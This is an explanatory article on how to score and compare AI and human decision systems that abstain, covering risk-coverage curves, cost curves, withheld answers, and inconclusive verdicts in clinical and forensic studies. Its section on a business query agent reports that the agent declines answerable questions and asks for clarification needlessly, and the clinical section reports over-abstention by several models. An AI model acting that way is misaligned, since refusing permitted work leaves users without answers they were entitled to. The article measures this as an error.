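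The averaged score k − (k − c)² accounts for hedges stated as a number. A wrong answer loses 0.36 points at 60% confidence and 0.90 at 95%. A right answer earns 0.84 at 60% and almost the full point at 95%. Verbal hedges are harder to score because "probably" might mean 60% to one person and 90% to another. A grader could assign a number to each phrase, but the score would then depend partly on the numbers chosen.

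Scoring confidence alone does not solve the problem. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect calibration score by answering every question wrongly with 0% confidence. Under the averaged score, that model would earn 0, the same as one that always abstained. A customer who ignores the confidence figure would act on wrong answers from the first model but get no answers from the second.

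## Comparing systems that abstain at different rates

Evaluators can use an error penalty to rank any two systems, but the ranking holds only for people who accept the penalty. Without one, they usually report coverage and selective risk, which often aren't enough to rank the systems. System B, with 80% coverage and 3.75% selective risk, is better on both measures than a system with 70% coverage and 5% selective risk. But System A, with 100% coverage and 10% selective risk, is better than B on coverage and worse on selective risk.

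Pietraszek calls abstaining classifiers "not directly comparable" and compares them by setting a cost for each abstention, a cap on the share of abstentions or a cap on the cost of errors. Different caps can favour different systems. If 1,000 claims arrive each day and staff can review 150, the cap on abstentions is 15%, which rules out B at its present threshold. A 5% cap on selective risk rules out A instead.

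Such a choice is implicit in some single scores. Hendrickx and colleagues describe one that counts the right answers a system gives plus the wrong answers it withholds, as a share of all cases. A scores 90% and B scores 84% (770 right answers given plus 70 wrong answers withheld, out of 1,000). For two systems with the same predictor, this score always gives the same ranking as counting each abstention as half an error. With two possible answers, abstaining stops being worthwhile at that weight, so the score penalizes abstention about as heavily as a score reasonably can.

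### A curve from ten cases

B's two numbers also depend on where someone set its threshold. A risk–coverage curve shows the operating points for every possible threshold. To draw one:

1. Switch off the rejector, so that the system answers every case, and record its confidence in each answer.
2. Sort the cases from the most confident to the least.
3. Keep only the first answer and calculate the selective risk. Then keep the first two, and so on down the list.
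4. Plot the selective risk against the coverage at each step.

Here are ten invented cases.

| Case | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Wrong so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | Right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | Wrong | 30% | 1 | 33.3% |
| 4 | 0.92 | Right | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.90 | Right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.84 | Right | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
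| 7 | 0.77 | Right | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.70 | Wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.62 | Right | 90% | 2 | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.55 | Wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

The right-hand end of the curve always shows the error rate without abstention, which is 30% here. Someone who can tolerate a selective risk of 15% would set the threshold between 0.70 and 0.77, and the system would answer seven cases. With a limit of 10%, it would answer only two. Raising the threshold can also increase selective risk. Cutting coverage from 70% to 30% more than doubles it, because the system still gets case 3 wrong but abstains on four cases it would have got right.

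A system whose curve lies below another's at every coverage is better at any threshold. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the coverage the insurer needs. If B is A with a rejector added, both lie on one curve, with A at the right-hand end and B further left.

Such a curve is harder to produce for some systems. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a system whose predictor and rejector were trained together may need complete retraining for each new rejection rate.

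### The area under the curve

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it, known as AURC. For N cases,

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

where R_k is the selective risk when the system answers only its k most confident cases. Lower is better. The ten cases give 18.7%. Sorting them at random would give 30% on average, and an ideal order, with all three errors at the bottom, would give 6.5%.

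*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets the area under the risk-coverage curve as the expected selective risk if coverage were chosen at random, with every level equally likely. An insurer would not normally choose coverage this way. Excellent performance at 20% coverage improves a system's area even if nobody would pay for software that leaves four claims in five undecided. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a practical consequence: a method that does well at 50% to 70% coverage can have a good area and still be the worse choice at 80%.

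Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found a more technical flaw. A wrong answer in position t raises the selective risk at every step from t onwards, by 1/t at first, then by 1/(t + 1), and so on. An error near the top of the list has a very large effect because the system has given few answers by then. In the ten cases, the error in third place accounts for about three quarters of the area.

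As a result, a system can be more accurate and rank its answers better, yet have a worse area. Suppose two systems, C and D, each answer ten cases.

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the wrong answers | 1 and 10 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the right one has more confidence | 50% | 43% |
| AURC | 30.3% | 25.9% |
| Area with generalised risk | 11% | 18% |

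D has a better AURC than C, although C does better on accuracy and ranking. C's AURC is worse because its most confident answer is wrong, which makes its selective risk 100% at 10% coverage.

The last row uses the alternative that Traub and colleagues propose. Their *generalised risk* divides the wrong answers by all the cases, including those on which the system abstained:

generalised risk = wrong answers given / all cases

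For B this is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. Averaging it over every coverage gives a new area, AUGRC, which is the average share of all cases that end in an undetected error. For a large test set, it is also half the probability that, of two cases drawn at random, both answers are wrong or the only wrong one has the higher confidence. (Traub and colleagues leave out the half, but their formula requires it.)

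Selective risk and generalised risk rank systems identically at any single coverage, because both divide the same errors by a fixed number. Their rankings can differ only when the risks are averaged over coverages, so the criticism does not apply to selective risk reported at, say, 80% coverage. Generalised risk cannot replace reporting both coverage and selective risk at one operating point, because a system that always abstains has a generalised risk of zero.

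Traub and colleagues ranked 13 methods of scoring confidence on six image datasets to test how much the choice of metric matters. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, one method had a better AURC than another despite lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking. The other method made 446 errors, but most of its AURC penalty came from a handful of very confident ones, on photographs that tended to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled. AURC may therefore partly reflect labelling mistakes in the dataset.

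### What later work made of the two areas

The older measure is still common. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls it a "popular summary metric", and Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, repeat the criticism by Traub and colleagues but go on working with AURC. They show that it is an ordinary average of errors in which each error has the weight

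−ln(1 − G)

where G is the share of cases with lower confidence. An error at the median has a weight of 0.69, and one that is more confident than 99% of cases has a weight of 4.6, nearly seven times as much. With AUGRC the ratio is about two to one. Zhou and colleagues also prove that estimates of AURC from a limited sample are generally biased, although the bias disappears as the sample grows.

*Trust, or Don't Predict* (2025) objects that two models with the same AURC can distribute their errors very differently across confidence levels. The same is true of AUGRC.

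In their usual form, both areas also treat all errors as equally serious. If two systems each make one error, in fifth place, their areas are equal even if one wrongly pays for a suitcase and the other wrongly pays for a new roof. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *UtilityBench* that no measure based only on the order of right and wrong answers can reflect this difference, and that AURC can even rank the system whose errors cost more overall as better. Generalised risk can be calculated using a cost in place of a simple right or wrong, which they concede is a partial remedy.

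Lei and colleagues' own measure weights each error by its consequences, as judged by language models. In a test of 20 language models, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%, but Gemini scored higher, 0.82 to 0.73. The weighting is only part of the reason. Half the questions called for an abstention, and Gemini abstained on 92% of those, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For this comparison, the researchers recorded only whether each model answered, so the scores are little evidence of how well the models rank their answers by confidence.

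### Cost curves

A cost curve compares systems using the cost of an abstention relative to an error, which the insurer may roughly know, rather than averaging over coverages. If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs r, then on 1,000 claims A's total cost is 100 whatever r is, and B's is 30 + 200r. The table also includes a system that abstains on every claim, which costs 1,000r.

| Abstention cost r | System A | System B | Abstain on everything |
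|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 70 | 200 |
| 0.35 | 100 | 100 | 350 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 130 | 500 |

B is the cheapest of the three when an abstention costs between 3.75% and 35% as much as an error. Below that range, sending every claim to a person is cheaper, and above it, A is cheaper. An insurer that doesn't know whether this ratio, r, is 0.1 or 0.2 can still choose B with confidence, which it couldn't do from either area alone.

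Each of these lines shows a system at one threshold. Friedel (2005), in *On Abstaining Classifiers*, varies the threshold and plots each system's lowest achievable cost at every ratio. For the ten cases above, cost is lowest when the system answers two cases if r is below 0.2 and seven if r is between 0.2 and 0.5. Two systems that differ only in their thresholds have the same curve, so any gap between the curves reflects a difference in the predictors or in how they rank cases.

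Friedel's full version has two cost axes, because a wrong payment and a wrong denial may cost different amounts. Subtracting one system's surface from the other's shows which is cheaper for each combination of costs, and by how much. The version that is easier to read assumes a fixed mix of classes, so the insurer would need to redraw it if fraud became more common. Friedel also chooses thresholds on data kept apart from the final test, because picking the cheapest threshold for each ratio on the test cases would make every system look better than it is.

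The method extends earlier cost curves, which were designed for classifiers that always answer. Drummond and Holte (2006) argue in *Cost Curves* that such curves are better for most purposes than the usual plots of true and false positives, partly because they can show confidence intervals and whether the difference between two classifiers is statistically significant.

### What would the system have answered?

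Drawing any of these curves requires the answers that the system withheld. The insurer has them if its log stores the best candidate answer, but a vendor may keep them hidden. Choe and colleagues describe two image-recognition services, each with a free version that abstains and a paid version that always answers. A customer who has tried only the free versions wants to know which paid version to buy.

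They treat the withheld answers as missing data, as a medical statistician might treat patients who drop out of a trial. Let S be the score of the system's answer to a case, whether or not it gives that answer out. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the *counterfactual score*

ψ = E[S]

is the accuracy the system would have if it had to answer everything. It usually differs from accuracy on answered cases, because systems tend to abstain where they are weak.

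Let X be the case, and let R be 1 if the system abstains and 0 if it answers. Two assumptions make it possible to estimate ψ from the visible answers:

- Among cases with the same X, abstaining is unrelated to the score. This holds if the test cases are independent of the training data, because the system then has no access to the right answer beyond what X reveals.
- On every kind of case, the system has at least some small chance ε of answering. Statisticians call this positivity.

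Under these assumptions, ψ = E[μ₀(X)], where μ₀(x) is the average score on cases like x that the system answered. Suppose a system receives 500 simple claims and 500 complicated ones, and within each group chooses at random which to answer. It answers 400 of the simple claims and gets 95% right, and 100 of the complicated ones and gets 70% right. Its accuracy on answered claims is 450 out of 500, or 90%. But complicated claims make up half of the total and only a fifth of the answers, so weighting each group by its share of all claims gives a forced accuracy of 82.5%.

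Real cases don't come in two neat groups, so Choe and colleagues fit two statistical models. One predicts the score, μ₀(x), and the other predicts the probability of abstaining, π(x). For each case they calculate

μ₀(x) + (1 − R)/(1 − π(x)) × (S − μ₀(x))

and average the results. The first term is the predicted score. The second corrects it wherever the system answered, and counts an answer more heavily if the system rarely answers cases of that kind. The error in the final estimate depends on the two models' errors multiplied together, so two fairly good models can be enough.

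In a simulation with 2,000 cases, one classifier would have been 86% accurate and the other 74% if both had been forced to answer every case, a gap of 12 points. On the cases they answered, the gap was 5 points, 86% to 81%. Choe and colleagues repeated the simulation 1,000 times, calculating a 95% confidence interval for the true gap each time. With flexible models, the interval missed the true gap in 5% of runs, as expected. Without the correction term, it missed in 64% to 91% of runs. With simple linear models, the corrected method missed in every run, so it needs models that can capture the system's real pattern of abstention.

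They then compared classifiers on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, scoring the stated probabilities as well as whether the answers were right. Two of the classifiers used the same predictor but different thresholds, 0.8 and 0.5. The more cautious one had an answer rate 20 percentage points lower and a selective score 0.06 higher, so it could easily have been mistaken for a better classifier. The estimated interval for the difference in counterfactual score ran from −0.005 to 0.018, which correctly includes zero, since the predictor was the same.

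That success was partly luck. A fixed threshold breaks the positivity assumption, because the system never answers a case below it. Choe and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that the method worked because the two classifiers abstained on similar photographs and would have scored similarly on them. In general, a system's visible answers give no information about the cases it never answers, and it could be wrong on all of them. Most systems in use with a plain confidence threshold have this problem. Choe and colleagues suggest that auditors could require vendors' systems to answer a small random share of the cases on which they would otherwise abstain.

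### A and B again

If B's vendor hides the withheld answers, the insurer knows only that B's forced accuracy is between 77% (if all 200 are wrong) and 97% (if all are right). If the vendor then releases a random 20 of them and 13 are right, the estimated accuracy on the withheld answers is 65%. With so few claims, the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 82%, which puts B's forced accuracy between roughly 86% and 93%.

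The full log gives B's forced accuracy without any estimation. B's candidate answers were right on 130 of the 200 claims, or 65%, so its forced accuracy is (770 + 130)/1,000, or 90%, the same as A's. The two systems may therefore differ only in their thresholds. If so, buying B for its better predictions would be a mistake, because the insurer could get the same results by adding a threshold to A.

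Two predictors with equal accuracy can still give different answers. If each is wrong on 100 claims, they could be wrong on different ones and disagree on 200. The insurer can check by comparing their answers claim by claim, starting with A's record on the 800 claims that B answered. If A also got 770 of those right, B's advantage in selective risk comes entirely from leaving out the other 200.

Forced accuracy is the wrong measure if nobody will ever use the withheld answers. An insurer that always sends B's 200 claims to a reviewer doesn't need to know how B would have decided them, and a system designed for ordinary claims shouldn't be marked down for handling drone damage badly. Choe and colleagues contrast their score with the one that gives a system more credit the worse its withheld answers are. Their score suits a buyer who may switch the rejector off, or a hospital that needs a fallback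 when no specialist is available. It assumes that every case has a right answer. Overriding abstentions at random may be fine on old records but dangerous with live patients.

### What a fair comparison has to report

A comparison starts with the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each system on the same cases. Percentages alone don't show how much evidence there is. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage as well as the area under the risk-coverage curve, so readers can pick the coverage level they need. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) also gives the coverage each method reaches at a target risk, which is probably more useful to a buyer with a fixed error limit.

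Anyone who publishes an area should also explain how they calculated it. When several cases have the same confidence, *ShiftGuard* averages over all their possible orders, since otherwise the area depends on how the file was sorted. This matters for language models that repeatedly output "90%". *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that pooling the results of five test rounds can give an appreciably different area from averaging the five separate areas.

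The comparison also needs confidence intervals, especially when a system makes few errors. A system with a high abstention rate answers fewer cases and gets fewer of them wrong, so its low selective risk may be based on only a few errors. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals.

| Wrong answers | Selective risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 (System A) | 10% | 8.3% to 12.0% |
| 30 of 800 (System B) | 3.75% | 2.6% to 5.3% |
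| 3 of 80 | 3.75% | 1.3% to 10.5% |
| 0 of 80 | 0% | 0% to 4.6% |

On a tenth of the data, B's result would be compatible with a true risk as high as A's. *Not Just How Much, But Where* computes its intervals by bootstrapping, recalculating the area on many random resamples of the test cases. This works well when there are many errors, but if the sample has no wrong answers, the resamples won't either, and the interval will run from 0% to 0%. For a system with no observed errors in 80 answers, the report should give the upper limit of 4.6%.

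## When "cannot conclude" is itself the wrong result

Each of the insurer's 1,000 claims had a correct answer, either "pay" or "deny". Some real files support neither answer, such as the burst-pipe claim with no date. The right result for that claim is "cannot conclude", and a system that pays it has made a mistake, even if a plumber later confirms that the pipe burst after the policy began.

When "cannot conclude" is the correct result for some cases, a system can make two new kinds of mistake. *Over-commitment* is giving a substantive answer to a case it should have left open. *Over-abstention* is returning "cannot conclude" on a case it could and should have decided. Suppose a new batch of 1,000 claims includes 100 that nobody could decide from the file.

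| | File supports an answer (900) | File does not (100) |
|---|---|---|
| System answers | 760 right, 30 wrong | 30 over-commitments |
| System abstains | 110 over-abstentions | 70 right abstentions |

The over-commitment rate is 30% (30 out of 100), and the over-abstention rate is about 12% (110 out of 900). The 30 wrong answers need a separate count because the system was right to decide those claims but decided them incorrectly.

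Accuracy, counting both right answers and right abstentions, is 83%. A more cautious system could get the same score with 730 right answers, 30 wrong ones, 140 over-abstentions and no over-commitments, and the difference would probably matter to the insurer.

A system can over-abstain even when its rejector is set correctly. If it follows Chow's rule perfectly but has less information than the person who judged the claim decidable, it will still over-abstain. Given the information it has, abstaining may have the lowest expected loss.

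### Who says that a case is undecidable?

To fill in such a table, someone has to supply a *reference verdict* for every case, including the undecidable ones. A plumber can say when the pipe burst, but deciding whether the file was good enough to settle the claim takes judgement.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides reference verdicts for 750 questions about real, anonymised hospital patients. An AI system searches the patient's record and returns "yes", "no", "indeterminate: lack of data" or "indeterminate: medically ambiguous". "Lack of data" means the record is missing something the question depends on, and "medically ambiguous" means the evidence is there but doesn't support a single interpretation.

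One group of questions asks whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The evidence is the level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In outline, the verdict is

- yes, if any reading in that time is at least 0.3 mg/dL above the patient's baseline, or at least 1.5 times the baseline
- no, if there are at least two readings and none is that high
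- lack of data, if there is no baseline, the time of the scan is unclear, or there are too few readings to rule out a rise
- medically ambiguous, if the patient is on long-term dialysis, for example, so that the usual thresholds don't apply.

One high reading is enough for a yes, but one normal reading isn't enough for a no, because the level could have peaked later. Someone could reasonably dispute that rule. If one normal reading were enough for a no, some cases would move from "lack of data" to "no", and a system that abstained on them would be marked wrong instead of right for the same output. Chatrath and colleagues mark whether each rule comes from a published guideline, established clinical knowledge or their own choice, which helps critics see what they are disputing.

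Clinicians checked the rules, but three AI systems applied them, and the majority verdict became the reference. The three systems agreed on 556 cases, split two to one on 183, and gave three different verdicts on 11, which went to clinicians. Clinicians then reviewed a sample of 75 cases. They agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts in the sample, but only 18 of the 24 two-to-one verdicts.

If that sample is typical, clinicians would reject about 46 of the 183 split verdicts, or 6% of the whole test. The two best systems are half a percentage point apart, so their order could easily depend on disputed verdicts. The clinicians also worked from the AI systems' reports instead of searching the records, so they could have missed the same evidence the systems missed. When two clinicians reviewed the same 25 cases, they agreed on only 80%.

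### Sixteen systems on hospital records

Chatrath and colleagues measure the two mistakes separately. Let D contain the two definite verdicts, "yes" and "no", and let A contain the two indeterminate ones. With y as the reference verdict and ŷ as the system's verdict,

over-commitment rate = (cases with y in A and ŷ in D) / (cases with y in A)

over-abstention rate = (cases with y in D and ŷ in A) / (cases with y in D)

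A missing or unreadable verdict counts as incorrect, so a system can't raise its accuracy by crashing on difficult cases. But such a verdict isn't in D or A, so it doesn't add to the numerator of either rate. A crash on an undecidable case therefore lowers the over-commitment rate as much as a correct abstention would. Confusing the two indeterminate verdicts also reduces accuracy, but doesn't affect either rate.

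The table shows five of the 16 systems. The published rates all fit a split of 150 undecidable and 600 decidable cases, which gives the counts in brackets.

| System | Accuracy | Over-commitment | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 38.7% (58) | 7.7% (46) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 32.0% (48) | 10.5% (63) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 21.3% (32) | 11.2% (67) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8% | 39.3% (59) | 16.5% (99) |
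| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 55.3% (83) | 10.5% (63) |

All 16 systems over-committed at a higher rate than they over-abstained, and Chatrath and colleagues conclude that every system abstains too little. The rates don't establish that, because a system that abstained on a random fifth of the cases would show the same pattern while abstaining exactly as often as it should, about 150 times. It would over-commit on 80% of the undecidable cases and over-abstain on only 20% of the others.

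By count, however, seven of the 16 systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, made more over-abstentions than over-commitments. Their main problem seems to be abstaining on the wrong cases, whereas MiniMax M3 also abstains too rarely. Chatrath and colleagues note that the difference in rates also appeared in a 148-case subset with a larger share of undecidable cases, but random abstention could produce the same pattern there.

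In one case, nobody had tested the abdominal fluid of a patient with liver disease, so the record could neither confirm nor rule out an infection. The reference verdict was "lack of data". Thirteen systems answered yes or no, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%, so a 75% threshold would have accepted all of their answers. GPT-5.6 Sol answered no even though its response included a note that an important possibility had not been investigated.

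The three systems that correctly abstained met none of the criteria for a sound investigation of that case. A correct abstention, like a correct answer, can therefore be luck. Repeating the question doesn't reliably expose mistakes. When Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times on the 148-case subset, each system gave the same wrong verdict all three times on 13.5% to 20.9% of the cases.

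### A business agent that errs towards caution

*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) describes QueryProof, a system that answers questions about a company's sales and customers from its database. A small language model with 7 billion parameters writes the database query, but fixed rules determine whether the system answers, asks for clarification, abstains or refuses. For example, if the company defines two kinds of revenue and a manager asks for "revenue", the system asks which kind the manager means.

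Lee compared QueryProof with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family that had no such rules. Of the 80 test questions, 40 had an answer, 16 were ambiguous, 16 were unanswerable from the database and 8 asked for something prohibited.

| Outcome | QueryProof | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 24 | 16 |
| Wrong number for an answerable question | 0 | 4 |
| Query failed to run | 0 | 16 |
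| Declined an answerable question | 12 | 1 |
| Asked for clarification needlessly | 4 | 3 |
| Answered an ambiguous or unanswerable question | 13 | 29 |
| Correctly clarified, abstained or refused | 19 | 8 |
| Held back, but with the wrong response | 8 | 3 |

QueryProof handled 43 questions correctly (24 answers and 19 other responses), compared with 24 for the larger model. QueryProof never gave a wrong number for an answerable question, but it declined 12 that it should have answered. A manager who gets no figure can look for it elsewhere, but one who gets a wrong figure may never find out that it is wrong.

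However, the zero error rate covers only 24 answers, so the 95% interval for the true rate runs up to about 14%. It also excludes the 13 answers to questions that had no single right answer. QueryProof over-committed on 41% of the 32 ambiguous and unanswerable questions, while the larger model over-committed on 91%.

The eight cases in the last row don't fit the four-way table well. QueryProof was right not to answer these ambiguous questions, but it didn't ask the manager the question that would have settled them. (Lee's text describes these eight as answered, but the outcome counts list them as unanswered.) A test that recorded only whether the system answered would have counted all eight as successes.

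Lee also tested QueryProof without its final layer, which withholds low-confidence answers or passes the question to a larger model. That version gave 26 right answers and two wrong numbers, and declined eight answerable questions. Adding the layer removed both wrong numbers but also lost two right answers, and the number of over-commitments stayed at 13. Lee attributes the weak confidence scores to the confidence model's training, which used only answerable questions. The model could give a complicated query a low score, but it had not learned to do so because a question was unanswerable.

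The comparison doesn't show that a small model is better than a large one, since only the small one had the rules. Lee also wrote the questions, the rules and the reference verdicts, and five phrases in QueryProof's vocabulary came from the test questions. Lee removed them before the test, but other design choices may have benefited from Lee's knowledge of the questions.

The reference verdicts were least stable for ambiguous questions. Lee judged 50 questions a second time without seeing the first verdicts and reached a different verdict on four, all of them among the 15 ambiguous questions.

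### One firearms study, several error rates

Forensic scientists have argued for years about "cannot conclude" verdicts from human examiners. A firearms examiner compares the marks on a bullet from a crime scene with those on bullets fired from a known gun. The examiner can report an identification (the same gun), an elimination (a different gun) or an inconclusive result.

*Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) tested 173 American examiners on bullets whose source the researchers knew. The table leaves out the few results the researchers excluded, such as those for bullets the examiner called unsuitable.

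| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 | 1,405 |
| Different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 2,842 |

The 20 false identifications and 41 false eliminations are undisputed errors, but the error rate depends heavily on how the 2,149 inconclusive results are counted.

| Treatment of inconclusives | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
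|---|---|---|
| Count as correct | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Leave out | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Count as wrong | 66.2% | 23.4% |
| Count as eliminations | 0.7% | 23.4% |

Based on the same 2,842 comparisons, a lawyer could tell a jury either that examiners wrongly link a bullet to a gun less than 1% of the time or that they fail to clear the wrong gun about two times in three. Chumbley and colleagues calculate the error rate the first way, though their main estimate, 0.656%, also allows for differences between examiners.

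Choosing between the first two rows means choosing between generalised risk and selective risk. Dividing the 20 false identifications by all 2,842 comparisons gives 0.7%, and dividing them by the 981 definite conclusions gives 2.0%. Researchers have had the same argument about handwriting. Kukucka (2022) objected in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* to a false positive rate of 3.1% (114 out of 3,713) because the denominator included inconclusives. Without them, the rate was 3.6%.

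Kukucka said that including inconclusives in effect counted them as correct. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, who ran the handwriting study, replied that they counted inconclusives neither as errors nor as correct, since an inconclusive doesn't add to the rate of right conclusions either (*Reply to Kukucka*, 2022). That is a fair defence of a full set of rates, but a weaker one of the 3.1% alone, because any examiner could lower that figure by calling more comparisons inconclusive.

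### Is an inconclusive result an error?

According to a 2024 review by Swofford, Lund and colleagues, *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, Dror and Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive verdict is right if the marks were too poor to decide and wrong if they were good enough. To measure over-abstention, they would take the reference verdict from a panel of independent experts or from the consensus of the examiners in a study. *The Neglected Error* (2024) reports Scurich's later argument that inconclusives are not "a pass", and that treating them as neutral makes the published error rates less credible.

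Researchers who fire the bullets know which gun each came from, but not whether the marks were good enough to tell. *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014) therefore treated an inconclusive as an appropriate answer when an examiner found too little detail. The study also found that laboratories apply the categories differently. Some examiners said they could not report an elimination when both cartridge cases came from the same model of gun.

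The statisticians Hofmann, Vanderplas and Carriquiry take a position between these two. As CSAFE's *Treatment of Inconclusives in the AFTE Range of Conclusions* (2020) explains, they calculate one error rate for the examiner and another for the whole process. (CSAFE is a forensic statistics centre that Carriquiry directs, and AFTE is the examiners' professional association.) An examiner who correctly reports that a bullet is too damaged to compare has made no mistake, but the process has still failed to determine where the bullet came from. The statisticians also propose counting inconclusives as eliminations, so the question becomes whether the examiner made an identification.

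Their main evidence is that the rate of inconclusives differs between same-gun and different-gun comparisons. If examiners abstained only because of poor marks, the two rates should be similar. In the study by Chumbley and colleagues, they were 20% for the same gun and 65% for different guns. Chumbley and colleagues suggest that examiners were reluctant to report an elimination without the gun in hand, and that some laboratories forbid it. One examiner admitted hesitating to eliminate a bullet despite being very confident that it came from a different gun. By Dror and Scurich's standard, that looks very much like over-abstention, although a laboratory's rules may have required it.

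Others reply that an inconclusive cannot be an error. According to the review, Arkes and Koehler argued in 2021 that it is a statement about the evidence and makes no claim about the gun. Swofford and colleagues agree that it is neither correct nor incorrect, but add that it can be "appropriate" or "inappropriate", depending on whether the examiner followed the method. If the method requires an identification when certain features match, an examiner who finds those matches and still reports an inconclusive has not followed the method.

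They also criticise using consensus as a reference, because agreement shows only that examiners are consistent. That seems right for accuracy, since a hundred examiners can make the same mistake. But their own test depends on the method having clear criteria, and a laboratory whose rules made every result inconclusive would also pass it. They therefore want a separate measure of how well the method distinguishes same-gun pairs from different-gun pairs.

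Researchers still disagree about whether inconclusives are potential errors. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025) lists researchers on both sides, including Dorfman and Valliant, who think they are.

### What an inconclusive result reveals

For a court, what an inconclusive result suggests about the gun may matter more than whether it counts as an error. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) found that inconclusive results were common and tended to come from comparisons of cartridge cases fired from different guns. They argue that prosecutors should disclose these results to the defence.

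The bullet study shows how strong this evidence can be. Examiners could choose among three kinds of inconclusive: A, for some agreement between the fine marks; B, for too little detail to show agreement or disagreement; and C, for some disagreement. A result's strength as evidence of different guns is the share of different-gun pairs that received it divided by the share of same-gun pairs that received it.

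| Result | Same gun | Different guns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive A | 9.0% | 9.4% | 1.0 |
| Inconclusive B | 8.9% | 29.8% | 3.4 |
| Inconclusive C | 2.6% | 26.2% | 10.2 |
| Elimination | 2.9% | 33.8% | 11.6 |

An inconclusive of type A gives almost no evidence about whether the same gun was used, while type C is nearly as good a sign of different guns as an elimination. (The ratios for type C and eliminations are based on only 36 and 41 same-gun results.) A report that lists only "inconclusive" omits this information, as does an error rate that leaves inconclusives out.

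Swofford and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the full table of results for same-source and different-source pairs. In their example, two methods each have a 1% error rate. One returns an inconclusive for 10% of same-source pairs and 40% of different-source pairs, and the other does the reverse. An inconclusive therefore favours the defendant if it comes from the first method and the prosecution if it comes from the second.

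### Which treatment suits which purpose

A laboratory that wants to find examiners who make false statements can count only false identifications and false eliminations as errors. In answers published by CSAFE, Hofmann, Vanderplas and Carriquiry recommend this for evaluating examiners. The laboratory also has to check each examiner's inconclusive rate, because otherwise the safest way for an examiner to pass would be to call every comparison inconclusive.

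Counting inconclusives as failures is reasonable for measuring how often the process settles a case. The 66.2% for different guns is useful to a police force that wants to know how often an examination will fail to rule out a gun that wasn't used. But "share not eliminated" would be a better name for it than "error rate", which is misleading because almost all of those results were inconclusive rather than false.

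A jury needs to know how likely an identification is to be wrong, and Hofmann, Vanderplas and Carriquiry recommend giving courts this probability. In the bullet study, 20 of 1,096 identifications were wrong, or 1.8%, but that rate depends on how many of the pairs came from the same gun. About a third did. If only a tenth had, 7.6% of the same examiners' identifications would have been wrong. Swofford and colleagues object that the researchers chose that mix, and that forensic experts don't normally judge how likely a match was before the examination. Giving the full table avoids the problem, though jurors may need help to use it.

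Leaving inconclusives out is suitable for measuring only how often an examiner or system is wrong when it gives a definite answer. That figure is reasonable to publish alongside coverage, but on its own it has the same weakness as any selective risk.

Only a reference verdict can show whether a system was right to abstain. The best measures for an AI system are therefore its over-commitment and over-abstention rates, provided that somebody writes down what counts as enough evidence before seeing the system's results. Raw counts should accompany these rates, as the hospital systems show. Cases on which experts disagree are probably better reported separately, because a majority vote would count a reasonable minority opinion as an error.

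An abstention can be right for the system and still be a failure for the organisation. If a hospital took only one creatinine reading after a scan, a system that returns "lack of data" is correct, and the hospital learns that it needs to take a second reading. An insurer can score its burst-pipe claims the same way, crediting the system for detecting that the date is missing and attributing the failure to the form that didn't ask for it.

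## What it costs to pass a case on

Even when System B is right to abstain on the burst-pipe claim, somebody has to phone the customer for the date. A deferral takes a reviewer's time, and the reviewer may get the case wrong. The deferral also delays the decision for the customer and, when reviewers are busy, for everyone behind that customer in the queue.

The reviewer's time and errors are the easiest parts to put into a formula. Suppose a system gives E wrong answers and defers n cases, each error costs w, each review costs c, and the reviewer is right with probability a. Then

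total cost = wE + n(c + (1 − a)w)

Suppose an error costs the insurer 10 and a review costs 1. System A's 100 errors then cost 1,000. System B's 30 errors cost 300, and the 200 claims it sends to review cost another 200, for a total of 500.

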